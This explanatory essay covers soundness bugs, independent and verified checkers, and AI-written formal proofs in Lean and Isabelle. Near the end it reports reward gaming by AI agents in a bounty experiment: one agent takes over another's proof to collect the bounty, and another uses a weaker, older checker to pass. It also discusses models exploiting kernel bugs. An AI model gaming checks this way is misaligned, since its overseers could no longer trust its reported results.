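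A checker gives less protection if its author copied the kernel's design. Carneiro's lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was a port of the official code. Even separately written checkers don't protect against someone who knows which ones the reader will run and looks for a bug in each. Kumar's proof exploited a bug in each checker, whether or not anyone planned it.

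Lean4lean has also been useful because Carneiro is trying to prove it correct, and one of the theorems he needed turned out to be false. Each expression in Lean carries a record of how far its variables reach, packed into a fixed number of bits. If an expression was deep enough, the number no longer fitted, and the error handling replaced it with zero. The program then treated an expression that contained a variable as if it contained none, which made it possible to derive a contradiction. Carneiro found the bug entirely by failing to prove the theorem and working backwards. De Moura says verification would have exposed the Collatz bug too, but Carneiro had not yet reached inductive types.

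### Counting soundness bugs

Paulson advises anyone whose main concern is soundness to use HOL Light or HOL4. He says that Isabelle has had more bugs than those but "definitely far fewer than certain other systems". In January 2026 he had described some of the bugs in his own tradition. Isabelle had soundness bugs in 2005, 2015 and 2025. HOL88, an early version of HOL, had one, and Paulson himself had introduced one into LCF through pointer equality, a shortcut that compares two values by their location in memory. The 2025 Isabelle bug bypassed the kernel, so a smaller kernel could not have prevented it.

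This is a short list for four decades, but the number of known bugs depends on how hard people have looked. Breitner writes that for years very few soundness bugs turned up in Lean. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and there was a short spike of reports about Lean's kernel, its external checkers and other proof assistants. Three days before Kumar published his disproof, Lean released the fix for the bug that Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean attracts attackers because so many people now use it for AI-written proofs. A system with few users and no OpenAI researcher searching its kernel could have just as many bugs but far fewer known ones. Lean 3's clean history has the same weakness, since it ended before AI models were good at finding these bugs.

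Bug counts also include bugs of very different importance. The Collatz bug and the ones Selsam's system found were reachable only through metaprogramming, so an ordinary user was unlikely to trigger them by accident. A bug in how a system treats common definitions would matter more to honest users, even if it were the only one.

The structural argument for keeping code outside the kernel doesn't depend on these counts, because it covers mistakes nobody has found yet. This is the strongest part of Paulson's case, and it applies to Lean as much as to Isabelle. Breitner reports that Lean's developers are now simplifying its logic to make checkers easier to write.

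### Verified kernels

A proof that the kernel is correct would make its size less important. Paulson calls Candle "the ultimate" choice for soundness. It is a version of HOL Light written in CakeML, a dialect of ML with a verified compiler. Its developers used HOL4 to prove that every theorem Candle produces is valid in higher-order logic, and their proof extends to the machine code. Candle is still an LCF system, but its users don't have to worry about loopholes like those in OCaml.

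Lean acquired something similar in autumn 2026 with con-leche, a new checker written in Lean itself. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote both the program and its correctness proof, under heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which means that all of it can be interpreted as statements about sets, and the theorems are true under that interpretation. Since False is not true in any model, con-leche can't accept a proof of it. The proof covers Lean's logic as well as the checker's code, so it would also rule out a flaw in the theory of nested inductive types. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, with roughly 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

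The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. This is somewhat circular, as it was when Roßkopf and Nipkow verified their Isabelle checker in Isabelle. A bug in the official kernel would matter only if con-leche's correctness proof happened to depend on it, and other checkers can recheck that proof.

Unlike Candle's proof, con-leche's covers only the source code. A bug in Lean's compiler, or in the library it uses for large numbers, could still make the running program accept something false. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The translation, con-ron, is built with a different compiler. A bad proof would have to get past both checkers, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that they share a bug.

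On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Andrew Sutherland began checking it the same day. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that nanoda and con-leche both accepted the full exported proof and that lean4lean accepted each of its 175,187 modules. Nanoda finished in under half an hour. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), citing the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers written in different programming languages. All of these read an exported file of plain data, so malicious code in Alpöge's source could not have interfered.

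Stored proofs made this possible. Kumar's trick would have worked here only if a range of separately written programs, including two with correctness proofs, had all wrongly accepted the same expression.

Paulson's complaint about weight still has some force for very large projects. De Moura lists one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and says that people are proposing libraries of over a billion. He admits that the present way of running external checkers "does not scale to developments of this size". His team wants a more compact binary format for exported proofs and checkers that recheck only what has changed.

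## Isabelle proofs written by AI: what the kernel settles and what people must read

Long before language models could write proofs, Isabelle users relied on programs that they had no reason to trust. Sledgehammer, a tool that Paulson helped to create, sends goals to outside provers, large automatic programs that search for proofs without human guidance. They include Vampire, CVC5 and Z3, according to Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2026), in *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL*. Suppose the user knows that two sets A and B are closed and has to prove that A ∩ B is closed too. Sledgehammer works roughly like this:

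1. It picks out, from the thousands of theorems in Isabelle's libraries, those that look relevant to the goal.
2. It translates the goal and these theorems into the provers' input language and runs several provers at once.
3. When a prover reports success, Sledgehammer reads off which facts it used. Here there might be three: A is closed, B is closed, and the intersection of two closed sets is closed.
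4. One of Isabelle's own proof procedures, such as metis, proves the goal again from those three facts, with every step passing through the kernel.

The last step is usually quick because metis works from three facts instead of thousands. If the outside prover has a bug and reports a proof that doesn't exist, metis fails and the user loses a few seconds. If metis succeeds, the user keeps a one-line command that names the three facts, and Isabelle can recheck it later without the outside prover.

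A language model can write a proof script, have Isabelle run it, and use any error messages to try again. As with Sledgehammer, nobody has to trust the model or know how it found the proof, because code outside the kernel can't forge a theorem. But Sledgehammer cannot change the goal the user gives it, whereas a model that formalises a textbook also writes the definitions and the statements of the theorems, and the kernel can't check that these match the textbook.

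### Paulson's experiments with Claude

The programme of AITPM's *Workshop on AI and Theorem Provers in Mathematics* (2026) lists Paulson's talk, *AI and Isabelle*, under 8 April 2026. He began with autoformalisation, the use of AI to turn ordinary mathematics into formal proofs. In January, in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) had described how language models formalised large parts of James Munkres's textbook *Topology* in Megalodon, a small proof assistant, for about $100 in subscription fees.

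Paulson had mostly worked interactively instead. He used tools by Hanno Becker and Dominic Mulligan, who wrote Supervisionary, that let a model edit a proof inside Isabelle and see the result. He proved Urysohn's metrisation theorem, a well-known result in topology, by pasting in the textbook proof a few lines at a time. Bryant and colleagues report that this took about two and a half hours with Claude Opus 4.6 and produced 275 lines. Proving that the Ramsey number R(3,6) is 18 was much harder. Half of the proof depends on analysing a diagram, and Paulson didn't try that half.

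He also had Claude translate proofs from other proof assistants, with mixed results. Feuerbach's theorem says that the circle through the midpoints of a triangle's sides touches the circle inscribed in the triangle. John Harrison's HOL Light has a 214-line proof of it. Claude's translation was largely automatic, but it needed hints, including printouts of what remained to be proved at various points. A HOL Light script consists mostly of commands, so much of the reasoning is visible only when someone runs it. The Isabelle version grew to nearly 1,500 lines because of what Paulson called "verbose and needless calculations". He cut it to 900, partly automatically.

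The optional stopping theorem was easier to translate but worried Paulson more. It concerns a gambler who decides when to quit using only what has happened so far. If the odds are never against the gambler and there is a fixed limit on how long play can last, quitting later by such a rule never lowers the expected winnings. The converse also holds. Claude ported the theorem from Lean, along with material from two entries in Lean's library, in a matter of hours and without help. Paulson told the workshop that he had "no idea whether it is correct". He was presumably unsure whether the Isabelle definitions meant the same as the Lean ones, because he hadn't read them closely enough to tell. He probably wasn't suggesting that the kernel might have skipped a step.

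Paulson formalised the isoperimetric theorem with Claude. The theorem says that of all closed plane curves of a given length, the circle encloses the largest area. The proof needs a lot of library material, for example on functions of bounded variation. Paulson stopped the model when it went wrong, gave hints, did parts of the work by hand and suggested how to reorganise the result. He praised Claude's natural choice of names and its readable, well-structured proofs, but complained that the proofs were too fine-grained and often ran to thousands of lines with duplicated arguments.

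### A topology textbook in 24 days

At the other extreme, Bryant and colleagues let AI agents formalise Munkres's book in Isabelle with no human-written code. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote most of the outline and Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the remaining proofs. The agents eventually had to follow a strict method. They first wrote a proof with "sorry" at every step, a placeholder that makes Isabelle accept the step for the time being. Then they ran Sledgehammer, an older automated tool, on all the gaps at once to fill in the details, and split any step it couldn't prove.

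Kaliszyk (2026) reports in *Formalization and Automated Reasoning in the Age of LLMs* that the project had 78,277 lines and 693 proved statements after 19 active days. The final count, on 3 April, was 85,472 lines and 806 statements after 24 active days, with no placeholders left. The project cost about $160 in subscription fees. People intervened 129 times during Claude's part of the work, often to stop it from calling slow proof procedures or picking out the easy goals.

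People then read about 53,000 lines of the result in detail, sampled the rest, and found errors that Isabelle could not detect. The most serious was in the definition of a topology. A topology on a set X is a collection of subsets of X, called the open sets, that meets certain conditions. The AI's definition did not require the open sets to be subsets of X, so {∅, {0}, {1}, {0, 1}} counts as a topology on {0}, although 1 isn't in that set.

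Bryant and colleagues say that no proved theorem is wrong, because the theorems state explicit assumptions that make up for the weak definitions. This can't be the whole explanation, since the assumption is often the weak definition itself. The effect of a weak definition depends on where it occurs in the theorem. A theorem that assumes T is a topology on X covers everything Munkres calls a topology and some other collections, so it proves at least as much as the textbook does. But if the theorem concludes that T is a topology on X, it proves less than it seems to, because T could be one of those other collections.

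Some formal statements also differed from the book's. The formal version of Munkres's Lemma 23.1 only spells out the definition of connectedness, whereas the book's lemma gives a different way of recognising connected subspaces. The formal Theorem 19.1 lacks the clause that distinguishes the product topology from the box topology. Bryant and colleagues call the formalisation "correct but rough" and think an expert could clean it up in days rather than weeks.

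### What no kernel checks

Paulson gives a simpler example of a worthless theorem, one that assumes "for all z, z ≠ 0". Someone might write this when they mean that one particular z is not zero. Taking z to be 0 gives 0 ≠ 0, and any conclusion follows from that contradiction. The kernel is right to accept the theorem, because the conclusion holds whenever the assumption does. But the assumption is never true, so nobody can use the result.

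Wrong definitions are harder to spot, and a successful proof rules out only some of them. In the optional stopping theorem, if the translated definition let the gambler look into the future, the gambler could quit at the peak of a fair game, and carrying on would lower the expected winnings. The theorem would then be false, and Claude could not have proved it. If the definition instead allowed only quitting times fixed in advance, the forward direction would still be true, but it would cover hardly any of the quitting rules it should. The converse would be false, so a proof of both directions is better evidence for the definition than a proof of one.

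Only the definitions that the final statement uses, directly or through other definitions, have to be right. A definition in Isabelle just gives a name to an expression. If a proof about prime numbers defines an auxiliary notion wrongly, one could replace the name with the expression throughout. The steps would still be valid, and the statement about primes would not change.

Paulson also tells of a student whose proof went into an endless loop. Isabelle's interface lets users carry on with later proofs while an earlier one is still running, so the student's later proofs relied on a result that Isabelle never finished proving. The kernel never produced that theorem, so it hadn't accepted an invalid proof. Anyone who processes the whole development from the beginning will notice that it doesn't finish. It also makes sense to search AI-written files for leftover placeholders and added axioms.

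### Legible proofs and compiled code

In 2022 Paulson proposed proof scripts that people can read as a third basis for trust, alongside the protected kernel and the independent checker. Sceptics would then not need to rely on computers at all. A script should therefore make its structure and intermediate claims explicit. He added that legible proofs can expose wrong definitions, "since the proof steps won't follow the expected line of reasoning".

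By April 2026, Paulson valued readability more than proof objects. In his post on Lean, he wrote that the "ultimate transparency" is a text that a human being can read, rather than an object that a computer can check. AI had also made such texts easier to get. Claude's proofs were messy but legible, and Paulson found them easy to tidy with Sledgehammer, which can often replace a long calculation with one line.

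At the workshop Paulson considered but rejected the opposite view, that people should use AI proofs without reading them, as they have done with the machine code written by compilers since the 1950s. He argued that a compiler starts from a program in a precise language, while mathematical texts contain gaps and errors. Formal proofs can also be readable, unlike machine code, and people want more from a proof than "computer says OK". His worry that a language model might exploit a soundness bug was another reason.

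The point about precision is the most convincing of these. A compiler is correct if the machine code does what the source program specifies, and people have proved compilers correct in that sense. But no one can prove that a formal definition captures what Munkres meant, so somebody has to compare the two. That is a reason to read the definitions and theorem statements, but a much weaker reason to read every proof.

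The worry about soundness bugs is a change from 2022, when Paulson dismissed precautions against a dishonest contractor as paranoia. A model could exploit such a bug without the motive and considerable skill a contractor would need, just by generating attempts until Isabelle accepts one.

There is little evidence so far that AI agents exploit kernel bugs on their own. In December 2026 Breitner called the concern theoretical. He had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" made to look that way. Kaliszyk reports something closer to what Paulson feared. He and two colleagues set four AI agents to work on algebraic topology in Megalodon and offered them bounties for finished proofs. One agent took over another's nearly complete proof of 3,716 lines, finished it and collected the bounty. A second, called Charlie, found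 an older and more permissive version of the checker, which Kaliszyk lists as a "rule exploit". Charlie didn't need a soundness bug because it had access to a weaker checker. Whoever sets up such a system can prevent this by running the final check somewhere the agents can't access.

Reading a proof could also help guard against a soundness bug. A reviewer of the false Collatz disproof could tell that it relied on a trick. But that proof was short, and a trick is much easier to hide in a long one. For long proofs, several separately written checkers, or a verified one, offer better protection.

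### How much does anyone have to read?

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic produced with Claude has about 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,511 theorems and roughly 533,000 supporting lemmas. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need over twelve years to finish it. AI-written proofs in ordinary prose can also be too long to read. Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that the AI-written draft of the Riemann proof ran to 250,000 pages and that Levent Alpöge decided not to post it.

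Tidying shortens AI-written proofs, but not enough. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, writes that pruning cut an AI formalisation of sphere packing in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. That is proportionally a somewhat larger saving than Paulson made on Feuerbach's theorem. Cutting the Fermat proof by the same proportion as the sphere packing proof would still leave over five million lines.

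People disagree about what an unread proof is worth. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that a theorem earns belief only after people have read it, criticised it and made it part of their own thinking. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this to the 722 AI-written manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, which they call "industrial pollution". By their standard, even Paulson's tidied proofs would be worth little until a community had absorbed them. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says he cares about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability for science and civilisation. A correct proof can serve that purpose even if nobody reads it, provided people know what it proves.

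Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has set out how to find that out. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, he lists questions to ask about AI-written Lean code before believing that it proves a theorem. He begins by asking whether the formal statement matches the informal one. His example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a statement, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean user would notice the mistake in two lines of code. Nobody could prove this version, but other mismatches get through. About 290 of OpenAI's results came with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI never claimed that it did.)

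He then asks whether the code compiles, which can be hard to check in practice. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. He advises running such code in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete the user's files.

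Reading only what the statement depends on saves a lot of work. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and the file with the final statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of Axiom's AI-generated library. Only about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions it needs. Reading them at ten seconds a line would take two days, though definitions deserve more time than that. Even so, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This resembles Paulson's argument that proofs expose bad definitions, except that no one has to read the proof. It has the weakness described above, because a proof rules out definitions that make the statement false but not those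 that make it too easy to prove.

To decide whether a theorem is true, then, it should usually be enough to read the statement and its definitions and recheck the rest in Isabelle. People may also read the proof to understand why the theorem holds, reuse the ideas or maintain the library. Paulson's demand that people inspect AI proofs makes most sense for these purposes, in work on the scale of his own 900 lines.

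It also matters more in Isabelle, where users worried about a soundness bug have fewer independent checkers than in Lean. In the summer of 2026 Dmitriy Traytel, an Isabelle developer, had Claude formalise a paper on financial mathematics co-written by his second cousin, Misha Shkolnikov. The proof was finished after three weeks and ran to more than 100,000 lines. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, a guest post on Paulson's blog, Traytel (2026) calls himself "quite clueless about financial mathematics" and says he is in no position to discuss the mathematical side. The main theorem's statement is complicated, and Shkolnikov and his co-authors are the obvious people to judge whether it matches their paper, but they would have to read it in Isabelle.
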